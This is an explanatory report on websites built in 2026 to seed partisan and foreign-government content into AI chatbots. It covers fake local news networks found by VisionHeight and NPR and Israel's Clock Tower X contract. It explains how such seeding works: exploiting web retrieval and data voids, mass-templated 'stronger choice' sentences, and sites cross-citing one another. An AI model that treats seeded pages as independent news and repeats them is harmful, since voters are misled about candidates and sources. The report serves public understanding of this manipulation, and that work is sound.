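# Websites built to feed partisan election content to AI chatbots in 2026

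## What was reported in October 2026, and how chatbots find their facts

In the weeks before the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, security researchers and journalists described networks of websites that looked like small American news outlets and promoted particular candidates. Fake local news sites, nicknamed "pink slime", are an old device in American politics, but the 2026 sites appear to have been written for a new audience, chatbots. The term here covers conversational AI products such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, as well as the AI answers that search engines show above their links. Such a site could reach voters who never visited it if they asked a chatbot about a local race and the chatbot repeated the site's content.

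States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how chatbots handle voters' questions, cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey which found that about half of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about four in ten used them to search for information. AI answers in search engines reach even more people. According to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, 60 percent of Americans say they read AI summaries of search results, while roughly 10 percent get news from chatbots. In Britain, 13 percent of eligible voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 general election (Carnegie Endowment 2026).

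### The Semafor item

By 24 October, the American news site Semafor had published a short item covering the American story alongside events in Israel and Brazil. That is the date of an Arabic summary in an Emirati newspaper, Emarat Al Youm's *"سيمافور": تلاعب ممنهج بالذكاء الاصطناعي لتوجيه الانتخابات في أميركا وإسرائيل والبرازيل* (2026). The headline means roughly "Semafor: systematic manipulation of AI to steer elections in America, Israel and Brazil". According to the summary, Semafor began by charging that partisan actors were manipulating AI platforms into repeating misleading information ahead of decisive votes in all three countries. The specific claims that follow are narrower and differ by country.

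The fake news sites are confined to the United States. Semafor reported that cybersecurity firms, which it did not name, had detected thousands of AI-made websites posing as American local news. It quoted one firm as saying that the builders had written them for the AI systems voters consult rather than for the voters themselves. The most likely source of the quotation is VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence company. Nine days earlier, *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the security news site CyberScoop, had described VisionHeight's findings in very similar terms. But VisionHeight first counted 37 websites, so "thousands" must come from another firm's work or from loose counting.

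Semafor made two claims about Brazil and Israel. It said both countries were struggling to contain a flood of deepfakes, which are synthetic videos, images or recordings of real people. It also said, crediting the Times of Israel, that experts had warned that voters were more open to influence from chatbots, which could sway opinions and discourage people from voting. Semafor didn't mention a network of fake news sites in either claim. The experts' warning also doesn't show that anybody had tampered with a chatbot, since a chatbot can favour a party because of a bias it picked up in training, or simply get an election fact wrong.

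Officials in both countries had had similar worries for some time, though their warnings would apply even if no one had built a fake newspaper. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the head of Brazil's electoral court warned in January that chatbots could contaminate the vote, and that in March the court barred them from recommending candidates. In Israel, Walla's *ועדת הבחירות מזהירה* ("The elections committee warns") reported a senior election official's concern about political bias in chatbots and the use of personal information to influence voters.

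Semafor's last source was an unnamed expert who had told Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, that people should stop treating AI safety as a finish line and aim for resilience. Transformer had covered the politics of AI in the midterms since *The AI midterms have already begun*, published more than a year before the vote. The expert's remark is a policy opinion and adds no evidence about the websites.

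All this happened during a busy election period. Brazil had held its first round on 4 October. Nicola wrote beforehand, in *Brazil's Ambitious AI Electoral Framework Confronts a Test*, that 155 million people were due to vote in a presidential race led by Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro. The only Brazilian vote that could still follow was a runoff, and the constitution puts any runoff on the last Sunday of October, which was the 25th. Israelis voted on 27 October and Americans a week later.

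The words "partisan" and "misleading" in Semafor's opening charge call for some caution, even for the United States. "Partisan" fits the sites' content well enough, but applying it to the people behind them is an inference, because VisionHeight did not attribute the network to anyone and NPR, the American public broadcaster, could not find out who ran the sites. A site that poses as a newspaper is misleading about what it is, but a page on it can still list a candidate's real positions accurately while leaving out the opponent's. Whether the pages contained falsehoods has to be checked page by page.

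### Two routes from a web page to an answer

A language model is the trained system behind a chatbot. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict which piece of text is likely to come next. To set the parameters, a developer collects an enormous body of writing, called the training data, much of it from the web. The developer runs the model over this data repeatedly, adjusting the parameters slightly each time so that the predictions come closer to the actual text. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and releases it. The parameters then stay fixed until the developer trains a new version, so a model released in the spring has no training data about a campaign that began that summer.

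Developers get around this limit with web retrieval. When a user asks a question, the chatbot sends one or more queries to a search engine, retrieves a handful of pages, and gives the model text from them along with the question. The model then writes an answer that can draw on that text, and the chatbot usually cites the pages with links.

Without retrieval, a model with parameters θ draws its answer from a probability distribution P<sub>θ</sub>(answer | question). A page in the training data can affect the answer only through the tiny change it made to θ, alongside billions of other pages. With retrieval, the distribution becomes P<sub>θ</sub>(answer | question, pages). The retrieved page doesn't change θ, but it is part of the model's input, perhaps as one of only five or ten pages.

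NPR's reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), a write-up of the test on a website that covers AI, the chatbot put the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

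Suppose first that the Beacon had influenced chatbots through their training data. A crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, would have had to copy the Beacon's stories before the developer closed the training set, and the stories would have had to pass the developer's filters for spam and duplicates. The model would then have had to learn a link between McCann and affordability from 16 short articles in a vast amount of text, and reproduce it months later when a voter asked. It would have given no source, because a model answering from its parameters has no page to cite.

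A site needs to do far less to influence answers through web retrieval. The Beacon's page needs to be in a search index when someone asks the question, and to look like a good match for a query about affordability in that district. If it does, the chatbot fetches the page and the model processes it within seconds. A story can shape an answer the day after it is published, but it stops having an effect once the search company drops the page.

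ChatGPT's link to the Beacon is strong evidence that it used retrieval. It is weaker evidence that the Beacon caused ChatGPT to put McCann at the top, since the chatbot may also have read other pages that favoured him, including his own campaign site. The results also varied by company. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), the original NPR report, found that ChatGPT's responses picked up the sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. This could be because each company chooses which pages its model gets to see, but there may be other causes.

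Much of the coverage uses the word "train" for both routes, which blurs them. Johnson writes that pages with ready-made answers can essentially train a chatbot to retrieve them, but the same passage describes the chatbot searching the internet when a user asks a question, which is retrieval, not training in the technical sense. A political consultant quoted by Reuters spoke of "AI-influence training". This loose usage does some harm because it suggests a lasting change inside the model, while the evidence mostly shows a chatbot reading a bad page.

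### Seeding and its relatives

Seeding means publishing web content so that chatbots will find and repeat it. The term refers only to that purpose, so seeded pages can be true or false, signed or anonymous, commercial or political. Seeding is also used outside elections. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) describes how an operation overseen by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, published hundreds of blog posts on Israel's behalf.

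Seeding relies on generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing and arranging pages so that chatbots retrieve and cite them. The name is modelled on search engine optimisation (SEO), the older practice of getting a page to the top of search results. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story of 26 October, describes a pitch to the campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger for governor of Massachusetts. The consultants proposed creating hundreds of policy pages for chatbots, paying for placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and revising the content repeatedly until the chatbots' answers matched the candidate's platform. The presentation's stated goal was to become "the recommendation inside the AI answer".

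That phrase captures the difference between GEO and SEO. As the UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out, a search engine offers a list of varied sources, while a chatbot gives one fluent answer. Someone who clicks on a search result sees the site's name and design, and can notice, for example, that all 16 of its stories are about the same man. A chatbot restates the site's claim in its own words and reduces the site to a small link that the reader may not open. The techniques of GEO and SEO overlap a good deal, and much GEO is ordinary publicity. A candidate who sets out a housing policy in plain sentences on an official website, so that a chatbot can quote it correctly, is practising GEO without deceiving anyone, whereas the fake local news sites deceive people by posing as local news outlets.

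"LLM grooming" is a harsher term for mass-publishing propaganda to shape what large language models (LLMs) produce, whether through training data or web retrieval. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, uses it for deliberate attempts to corrupt these systems. Its example is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 sites that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. Other writers use "data poisoning", a computer security term that strictly means tampering with training data but that people now also use for retrieval.

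Whether the American sites of 2026 count as grooming is partly subjective. They resemble the Pravda network in purpose but have far fewer pages, since VisionHeight's later, larger count found 460 in total. "Seeding" is the safer word. The small number doesn't mean the effort was futile, though, because a page that reaches a chatbot through retrieval competes only with other pages on the same question.

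A data void is a question on which few reliable pages exist, so whoever publishes on it is likely to be found. ISD reports that its earlier research had shown hostile actors influencing chatbots by targeting these gaps. American local politics is full of them, because candidates and voting rules vary by county or district and local newspapers are few. A void can also be a narrow question within a well-covered subject. There may be a fair amount of reporting on Michigan's 4th District but almost no sentence a chatbot could copy about which candidate is better on affordability. Newspapers seldom write such sentences, but the sites in VisionHeight's network did so constantly, repeating that a candidate was "the stronger choice" on housing, taxes and other issues.

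Semafor's item mentioned deepfakes alongside the websites, but the two work differently. A deepfake influences viewers directly by showing them an event that never took place. *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* (Kennedy, 2026) describes an Israeli example from Benjamin Netanyahu's feed on X, a clip in which artificial versions of Netanyahu and Donald Trump sit side by side laughing uncontrollably. A seeded page has to influence software first, and it may contain no invented facts. Labels and detection tools can help a viewer with a fake video, but they do nothing about a real, openly published web page that a chatbot has mistaken for a newspaper. The UK's Alan Turing Institute, in an analysis of AI misuse in the 2025 elections, also treats attacks on chatbots' data as a separate problem from sophisticated disinformation aimed directly at voters.

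## The fake local news sites: how many there were and what they said

VisionHeight counted 37 fake local news sites in six states, and published the count on 14 October in a blog post titled "Someone is manipulating your AI to swing your vote". According to Johnson, most of the research dealt with the AI answers in Google's search results. If the researchers also found the sites through those answers, their count is probably too low, because they would have missed any site that never appeared in one.

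By the next day the company had found more. Nitsan Daniel, its chief technology officer and co-founder, told Johnson that the operation covered at least 14 states and 460 pages. The states were Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Michigan, Mississippi, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas, Virginia and Wisconsin. The earlier figure of 37 was a count of websites, not pages, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The larger figure came without a new total for websites.

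Johnson reports that each state usually had five or six sites, which would mean a total of 70 to 84 in 14 states. The first count averaged slightly more than six per state, which would bring the total to 86. An average site would then have had only five to seven pages. The true number could be lower, because the states that VisionHeight found later may have had smaller networks, or higher if the company missed some sites. At six sites per state, even a network covering all fifty states would have only 300.

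In at least seven of the 14 states, the sites targeted one or more races for the US House of Representatives. Others covered races for secretary of state, the office that runs elections in much of the country, and for statewide judicial posts and local offices. Several of these contests are formally nonpartisan. Ballots in Michigan, Nevada and Mississippi give no party label for supreme court candidates, and many towns elect their officials the same way. Voters who normally follow a party have little information in such a race and may well ask a chatbot, which will find few other pages about it. Pages about these races are also harder to classify as partisan, because recommending a judge shows a party preference only to readers who already know which side supports that judge.

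### The word "thousands"

Semafor's "thousands" refers to websites, and Emarat Al Youm's summary gives no source for the count. None of VisionHeight's figures reaches a thousand. Several other counts published between 2024 and 2026 do, and one of them may be the source of the claim.

The best candidate for a figure from a cybersecurity firm is Check Point's count of newly registered domains containing "election" or "vote". A domain is a registered web address, such as example.com, which its owner may use for a website, use only for email or leave empty. Check Point's *The 2026 U.S. Midterms Have a Cyber Problem* (2026) reports about 1,300 new domains with "election" and 2,957 with "vote" in January, and about 1,140 and 4,010 respectively between 13 April and 14 May. The totals are roughly 4,260 for January and 5,150 for the later period, or slightly less if some domains contained both words.

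Most of these domains probably had nothing to do with fake newspapers. Candidates often register addresses such as "vote for Smith", and the spring of an election year is a natural time to do it. Check Point cautioned that registrations alone do not establish malicious intent, but noted that about one in ten new tax-related domains during the 2026 tax season had looked malicious or suspicious. If election domains were similar, around 500 of those registered in the later period would be malicious or suspicious. Check Point expected such domains to be used for phishing and fraudulent donation pages as well as misinformation.

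Check Point's keyword search would also have missed the sites VisionHeight identified. The address of one, tarheelstatereport.com, contains neither "election" nor "vote", and neither word appears in the names of two others, "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". People who want a site to pass for a newspaper give it a name that sounds like one, so there may be almost no overlap between Check Point's domains and VisionHeight's sites.

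Even so, the claim could have come from Check Point's post. In it, the firm reports that a Russian-linked operation called Doppelganger had cloned the websites of Reuters, The Washington Post and Fox News, and then gives the domain count. Someone who merged the two findings would think a cybersecurity firm had found thousands of fake news sites, although Doppelganger copied well-known national and international brands and did not invent local ones.

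At least one outlet had already misstated the domain figures. TechRadar's *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US midterm elections spotted going live* (2026) called the domains malicious in its headline and described them in the text as more than 5,000 websites that had appeared since January. That number matches the count for the single month from mid-April, so TechRadar changed both the period and the character of the domains. Landers (2026), by contrast, kept Check Point's caveat in *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats*. Landers also interviewed Kathy Boockvar, a former head of elections in Pennsylvania, who considered the growth in registrations a significant concern but worried that the report might itself frighten voters.

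NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, has a count closer to Semafor's description. Its catalogue lists sites that publish AI-generated news and information with little human oversight. *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) put the number at 1,121 on 11 November 2024. Alethea, a company that tracks online influence campaigns for business clients, reports that the catalogue had grown from about 2,000 sites to over 3,000 by March 2026. But a site can be listed without being American, local or political, and many exist to earn money from advertising.

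NewsGuard also has an older count of politically motivated sites that pose as independent local news outlets. Energy Daily reported that the count was 1,265 in 2024, compared with 1,213 websites of real local newspapers. Many of the partisan sites were much older than the current chatbots. The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre at Columbia University, had been studying one network, Metric Media, since 2019 and reported that it had more than 1,200 sites. If Metric Media was still about that size in 2024, it made up nearly all of NewsGuard's total.

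People also confuse these two NewsGuard tallies. NewsGuard's 2024 report on partisan sites put the odds that a site claiming to cover local news was fake at "better than 50-50", which follows from 1,265 fake sites against 1,213 real ones. Later that year, O'Connor repeated those odds in an article about AI-generated sites, right after giving a count of 1,121 such sites. With that count, fake sites would make up slightly less than half, even if every AI-generated site claimed to be American local news.

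Prism, an Israeli start-up, launched in May 2026 and presented itself as a remedy for American "news deserts", places without a local newspaper. Interlochen Public Radio (2026), a station in northern Michigan, found that Prism used AI to collect stories from local outlets, alter them slightly and republish them under the names of invented reporters, one of whom had the title "Dr." Prism had hundreds of sites and thousands of articles, and it had shut the sites down by August. The station complained about copied journalism and fake bylines, not about the promotion of candidates.

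| Who counted | What they counted | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionHeight, in Johnson | Sites in one network, six states | 37 | 14 October 2026 |
| VisionHeight, in Johnson | Pages in the same network, 14 states | 460 | 15 October 2026 |
| Check Point | New domains containing "election" or "vote" | About 4,260 | January 2026 |
| Check Point | New domains containing "election" or "vote" | About 5,150 | 13 April to 14 May 2026 |
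| NewsGuard, in Alethea | AI-made news and information sites of all kinds | Over 3,000 | March 2026 |
| NewsGuard, in Energy Daily | Partisan sites posing as local news, AI-made or not | 1,265 | 2024 |
| Interlochen Public Radio | Prism's AI-made local news sites | Hundreds | Closed by August 2026 |

None of these counts matches the claim, and "thousands" cannot be traced to any published count of AI-made sites posing as American local news. The claim could still be right if another firm has a list it hasn't published, but researchers had publicly documented only dozens of sites written for chatbots and several hundred pages. That is a normal size for this type of operation. Democratic operatives ran at least 51 locally branded sites in the previous midterms, including the Mile High Sentinel and the Southern Colorado Times, according to Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence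 voters in Colorado* (2022).

### What the pages said

The VisionHeight sites took their names from the nicknames of Michigan (the Wolverine State), Georgia (the Peach State) and North Carolina (the Tar Heel State). Within a state, some sites posed as hard news outlets and others as opinion or editorial pages. Johnson describes the text as unlike journalism or anything else a person would find coherent or compelling. Much of it was the "stronger choice" sentence, which the sites repeated hundreds of times, changing the wording slightly for each issue.

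The writer, or more likely a program, starts with a sentence that has blanks for the candidate and the issue, then fills in every combination. Three candidates and ten issues give 30 statements. VisionHeight's 460 pages average about 33 per state, so a handful of races and a modest list of issues would be enough to produce them all. This requires no research into the races. A person reading the pages would tire of the repetition after two or three, but a voter who asks a chatbot about housing may see only the housing sentence.

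Real newspapers also endorse candidates, but the endorsement usually comes from a named editorial board that discusses the opponent and gives reasons readers can dispute. Calling a candidate "the stronger choice" on housing gives no reasons, and because it's an opinion, readers can't check it against any record. They would need to know what each candidate proposes on housing and why the favored candidate's proposal is better.

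NPR's reporters found ten sites of a different kind, each promoting one Democratic candidate. It is unclear whether these were a separate operation or part of the network VisionHeight had found. The names suggest some difference, since the Kalamazoo Beacon is named after a city, whereas the known VisionHeight titles refer to whole states. A site that promotes a single candidate also has less use for a statewide name.

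The Beacon, the clearest example, covered only Sean McCann. A local outlet in Kalamazoo could be expected to cover the city commission, schools, courts, businesses and the weather, and during a campaign, the Republican candidate for the 4th District and races for other offices. The Beacon's narrow coverage doesn't show whether any of its stories was wrong, since a McCann supporter could have written 16 accurate articles about his record and proposals.

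Calling McCann's affordability plan the most detailed, as ChatGPT did, requires comparing it with the opponents' plans, but the site had no stories about the opponents. ChatGPT may have retrieved the rival candidates' own websites and compared their plans with McCann's, in which case the answer could be fair. Or it may have found only McCann's plan in the pages it retrieved and answered as if the opponents had none. In that case its claim would be unsupported, even though the source contained no false sentences.

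### Whether this was misinformation

"Misinformation" usually means false or misleading content, whatever the motive. For the fake local news sites, it could mean untrue statements about a candidate, true material chosen to favour one side, or a false claim to be a news outlet. The evidence differs a great deal among the three.

The evidence is weakest on whether the sites published untrue statements. The cases against VisionHeight's network and the Beacon are based on repetition, one-sidedness and disguise, and neither depends on a factual error about a candidate. Some of the 460 pages may well contain errors, particularly if a program wrote them and nobody checked.

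In the same campaign, chatbots repeated documented falsehoods from material other than the local news sites. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and describes how AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it.

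The Ballot Brief is a more awkward comparison because it contained errors but apparently didn't disguise what it was. It is an AI-built election reference site run by one person, Ben Torres Ezrick, previously chief marketing officer of the video platform Rumble. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation that found numerous mistakes on the site. It credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the error. It also merged two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and gave several House members the wrong committee jobs. These look like the mistakes of a poorly supervised automated process. Werdmuller worries about a rightward skew because of the owner's background, but merging the two Garcias doesn't obviously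 help either party.

One Republican network combined false statements, slanted selection and false identity. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified six sites in states with important Senate races, all run by One Nation, a political group allied with Senate Republicans. One Nation advertised the sites to people on Meta's platforms, so they are traditional fake local news sites, and nothing indicates that it designed them for chatbots. They are useful here because the reporters checked individual articles against the record.

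One of the six, the Alaska Navigator, reported in June that Senator Dan Sullivan was "leading efforts to combat fentanyl trafficking". The article exaggerated his role. Its only evidence was that he voted for a drug law in March 2025, as did 83 other senators. Sullivan wasn't the law's sponsor or one of its 16 original co-sponsors, and he signed on as a co-sponsor about a week before the Senate passed it. The advertisement for the article announced a "New Bill", although the only bill the article mentioned had become law in July 2025. In Georgia, the Peach State Post (a different site from VisionHeight's Peach State Bulletin) falsely suggested that Senator Jon Ossoff opposed increasing the Child Tax Credit.

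An article on a third site, Iowa Voice, praised the Republican candidate for the Senate for co-sponsoring a bill to abolish the federal estate tax, and presented the tax as a threat to family farms. Popular Information points out that the tax affects only 0.3 percent of farms, which the article left out. What the article said about the bill was accurate, but the omission could give readers a badly wrong idea of how many farms were at risk. The headline also attributed worry about the tax to Iowa farmers, though the article didn't quote or paraphrase any.

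The one-sided selection of facts on the sites written for chatbots is well documented. The Beacon's 16 stories are enough to establish it there, and NPR found that the other nine sites also each favoured a single candidate. VisionHeight's pages are slightly different because a sentence that declares a winner on housing goes beyond choosing which facts to mention. Campaign leaflets also favour one candidate, and few people would call an accurate leaflet misinformation, but these sites, unlike leaflets, hid their purpose.

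The best-supported charge is that the sites falsely presented themselves as news or editorial outlets. VisionHeight and NPR independently found that they existed to promote candidates. The Alaska Navigator, one of the One Nation sites, called itself "independent news covering the Last Frontier" and named its owner only in small, faint type at the bottom of the site. One Nation registered the domain on 20 March 2026, but the site carried an article dated January, which made it look older than it was. Code on the site showed that someone had added the article with FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content.

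The sites in VisionHeight's network also cited one another, as if they were independent. Readers have some reason to believe a report more when two independent newspapers carry it, because both would have had to make the same mistake. Five sites under common control give no such assurance, since one person can put the same sentence on all of them. A voter who followed the links would seem to find confirmation each time, and so might a chatbot that treated each site as a separate source.

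## Who builds and pays for such sites

When NPR published its findings on 30 October, four days before the vote, it had been unable to reach whoever ran the American network. VisionHeight had not named anyone, and Daniel told Johnson that she cared less about who had built the sites than about how easily others, foreign or domestic, could do the same. According to Bot Mutiny, the ten sites NPR examined are among VisionHeight's original 37, so there is probably one operator rather than two.

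JoAnna Mendoza, a Democratic House candidate in Arizona whom the network promoted, told NPR that she was not behind the sites and did not know who was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign organisation for House races, also denied involvement. McCann did not reply to NPR, and neither did three Democratic super PACs, American Bridge 21st Century, Tomorrow Together and House Majority PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate their spending with candidates.

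The campaigns' responses are limited evidence of who built or paid for the sites. Campaigns ignore many press enquiries in the last two weeks before an election, so silence is only weak evidence of involvement. A candidate's denial is believable, but it covers only what the candidate knows. If an outside group had built a site for Mendoza, the ban on coordination would have given it a good reason not to tell her.

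Most of the candidates on the 37 sites are Democrats, which suggests that a Democratic sympathiser built them. That could be a party committee, a super PAC, a rich donor or a volunteer with some technical skill. A marketing firm might also have built the network as a demonstration for future clients. It is less likely that a foreign government built it, or an opponent who hoped to embarrass the Democrats when somebody discovered the sites, but the content alone can't rule out any of these possibilities.

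The choice of races is slightly more informative. The Wolverine State Report covered five candidates for city councils in Michigan, and other sites in the network covered judges. A committee focused on winning House seats gains nothing from a city council race. The pattern better fits someone with a long list of favoured candidates and a program that could add another name at almost no cost. This evidence is thin, though, because a consultant with several clients would produce much the same list.

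NPR noted that most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. An attentive reader could tell which side a site was on, but not who had paid for it.

### How investigators trace a site

Investigators usually start with the domain's registration record, which shows when the domain was registered and through which company. Certificates, the files that let a browser open an encrypted connection to a site, provide a second set of dates because their issuers enter each one in public logs. VisionHeight and Andreas Sjöstedt, a co-founder of the forensics firm Erebus who had no part in VisionHeight's research, each gathered both kinds of data on the 37 sites. They found that all the sites were set up on 15 September and that all but one were registered within eight minutes.

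On average, the domains were registered 13 seconds apart, which suggests a bulk order or a script. This is strong evidence that the sites had a single operator but almost no evidence of who it was, because a party committee, a consultant and a foreign agency would all leave the same timestamps. The buyer's name would distinguish between them, but many registration companies hide it by default or replace it with the name of a privacy service. A visible name might also be false, or belong to a contractor who won't identify the client.

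The next step is to look for things the sites share, such as a server, a piece of code or an account for measuring visitors. The measuring account is the most useful because only its holder can see the results, so a stranger has little reason to put the account number on another site. A shared server is much weaker evidence, since one hosting company may put thousands of unrelated customers at the same address. Page designs are weaker evidence still. *Local News Hijacking* (2025), a review of seven campaigns between 2007 and 2024, lists templates from the publishing software WordPress among their shared features, but many honest small newspapers use WordPress too.

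Even a good match of this kind only connects websites with one another. To identify the person behind them, investigators must already know who owns at least one of the sites. The writing used to help too, because careless authors repeat favourite phrases or spelling mistakes, but that clue is weaker when a language model writes the text. VisionHeight suspected that the operator had used AI because the articles appeared in large batches in September and October.

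Popular Information identified six sites as One Nation's through advertisements on Meta's platforms, which disclosed who had paid for them. One Nation had spent between $198,900 and $274,640 promoting the sites. The money could not be traced further because One Nation is a type of non-profit that does not have to name its donors. It had also given more than $70 million to the Senate Republicans' super PAC during the same election cycle, so the advertisements were a very small part of its spending.

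Campaign finance reports can also fail to show who paid for a site. A committee reports its payments to a consultant, but a description such as "digital services" could refer to a network of fake newspapers or to ordinary emails. Someone who builds the sites without going through a committee may not appear in any report that investigators would think to search. The sums can also be tiny, since 37 domains cost around $500 a year at normal retail prices.

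The companies that sold the domains and hosting probably have payment details and login records, which they would normally release only to an official investigation. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened before the midterms. The article was about foreign operations. If Americans built the Michigan and Georgia sites, it is even less clear which agency would have investigated them.

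### Fake local news before chatbots

Investigators have had more success tracing the funding of older networks. The largest is Metric Media, a conservative network of about 1,200 sites. *'Pink slime' network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review a week before the 2022 midterms, reported the Tow Center's finding that political committees backed by oil, gas and shipping magnates had paid the $1.6 million. Conservative candidates received a range of campaign services through the network's local news sites.

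A company called Local Report Inc. owned the 51 Democratic sites of 2022. The Blaze's *Democratic operatives create more than 50 partisan websites disguised as 'local news'*, a conservative outlet's account of the Axios investigation, says the company had registered in Florida the year before. Proto Thema's *Democrats are operating a series of 51 'fake news' websites*, another account of the same investigation, says the company's operators worked from Washington and Florida. Reporters have no company name to follow for the 2026 network, as they did for these sites.

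Both sides had done this, but not equally, as Metric Media was more than twenty times as large as Local Report. In 2022, the Tow Center observed that left and right were both using partisan newspapers more. In 2024, nearly half of the 1,265 partisan sites NewsGuard counted were aimed at swing states, according to an Axios analysis that Energy Daily cites.

Some older cases ended without a confirmed owner. The California Courier gave no information about its ownership, although it wrote on Facebook, "Our mission is transparency." The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) examined its possible connection with the Lincoln Club, a conservative group that earlier research had linked to "local" sites around the country. The club was a likely owner because the Courier's site resembled those earlier ones. The club, its media arm, the Courier and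 the Courier's writers did not answer repeated requests for comment.

These operations had to attract human readers, which accounted for much of their cost and visibility. *Local News Hijacking* found that builders promoted their sites on social media and sometimes revived the names of defunct newspapers that people had once trusted. Local Report's sites mixed political items with stories on many other subjects. One Nation bought advertisements.

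A site written for a chatbot doesn't need to attract human readers. Daniel told Johnson that people who built fake websites in earlier elections had to get voters to read them, while the new builders try to get their content into the AI that people consult.

This makes the work cheaper, but I think the loss of the advertising trail matters more.

Popular Information could name One Nation because the group had bought advertising that carried a notice. A network that never advertises leaves reporters no such notice, and low visitor numbers no longer mean that it has failed. Patrick Warren, who studies online deception at Clemson University, told NPR that he saw little new in the sites, since advertisers have long disguised their messages in other formats. The practice is indeed old, but earlier versions were easier to trace.

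Renée DiResta, who studies influence campaigns at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable for campaigns and their allies to write for chatbots. She objected to their posing as news outlets, and told NPR that the ethical course would be to disclose the funding, or at least indicate that the sites were linked.

### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

The Israeli government is the best-documented client paying for such websites. Its contract is public because the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political publicity work for foreign governments in the United States to file their contracts with the Justice Department. Brad Parscale registered his firm, Clock Tower X, on 18 September 2025. He had signed the contract ten days earlier with the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group that acts as Israel's intermediary, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings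 show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026). YAC News used Anthropic's Claude to help research and draft the article.

In the contract, Clock Tower X agreed to deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT stands for generative pretrained transformer, the type of language model behind ChatGPT. The wording is clumsy, but Clock Tower X was almost certainly promising to affect how chatbots present a subject.

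The websites were one part of a larger publicity campaign. Shaw (2025), in *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, reports that the firm committed to making at least 100 videos, graphics and other items a month, along with 5,000 variants, mostly for young people on social media. The firm also promised 50 million paid ad views a month at under $2 per thousand, which would cost less than $100,000 a month.

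Reports give the value of the contract as $6 million, $9 million or $46.5 million. These figures are consistent if they refer to successive periods.

| Period | Monthly fee | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2025 | $1.5 million | $6 million | Shaw |
| January to March 2026 | $3 million, if spread evenly | $9 million | Poulson; period inferred |
| April to October 2026 | $4.5 million | $31.5 million | Clock Tower X's June filing |
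| Whole period | | $46.5 million | Quincy Institute |

The middle row is uncertain. Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, interpreted a filing of 26 December as raising the contract from $6 million to $9 million. If so, the first two periods would total $9 million and the whole contract $40.5 million. The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front*, a study of Israel's publicity spending, gives a total of $46.5 million, which is correct only if the $9 million was added to the $6 million rather than replacing it. The second-to-last row is more certain, since Clock Tower X (2026) filed a schedule of seven monthly payments of $4.5 million each.

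None of these sums is the price of the websites. The June schedule describes every payment as "Digital Advertising". The Quincy Institute found that Parscale's firm had paid the AI company SparkFire Technologies more than $6 million to run a mass texting campaign, and had sent $13 million of Israeli funds to Republican digital strategy firms and allies. A headline that pairs $46.5 million with a handful of websites therefore makes the chatbot work look far more expensive than it probably was.

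Reports also differ on the number of sites. Poulson listed nine brands, eight with websites and one, Allies for Peace, that distributed videos on YouTube. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reported nine websites. The Quincy Institute later listed 11, including Poulson's eight plus Cognitura, Compassion Pulse and The Truth About Iran, so the campaign seems to have grown.

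Each site has its own name and theme. Allyvia presents the American alliance with Israel as good for Americans, Econora covers trade, and Justorium defends the legality of Israel's military actions. Readers who found several of them might take them for separate organisations, as they might with the fake local newspapers. During the war with Iran, Clock Tower X's material described the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights, according to Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026).

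Unlike those newspapers, the sites disclose their client. Poulson found a notice at the foot of each site stating that Clock Tower X distributed the material on behalf of the State of Israel, and the same notice appears on an Allyvia page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February. The Department of Justice lists nearly forty submissions of the firm's publicity material between 29 May and 2 August 2026.

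Clock Tower X complied with the labelling rule by putting a notice at the foot of the page, but few people visit the sites. Most average a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to a Drop Site article carried by the Quincy Institute. In a test published on 28 July, Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether enhancing military cooperation with Israel was beneficial for the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. The answer gave no sign that a foreign government had paid for the site, YAC News reports.

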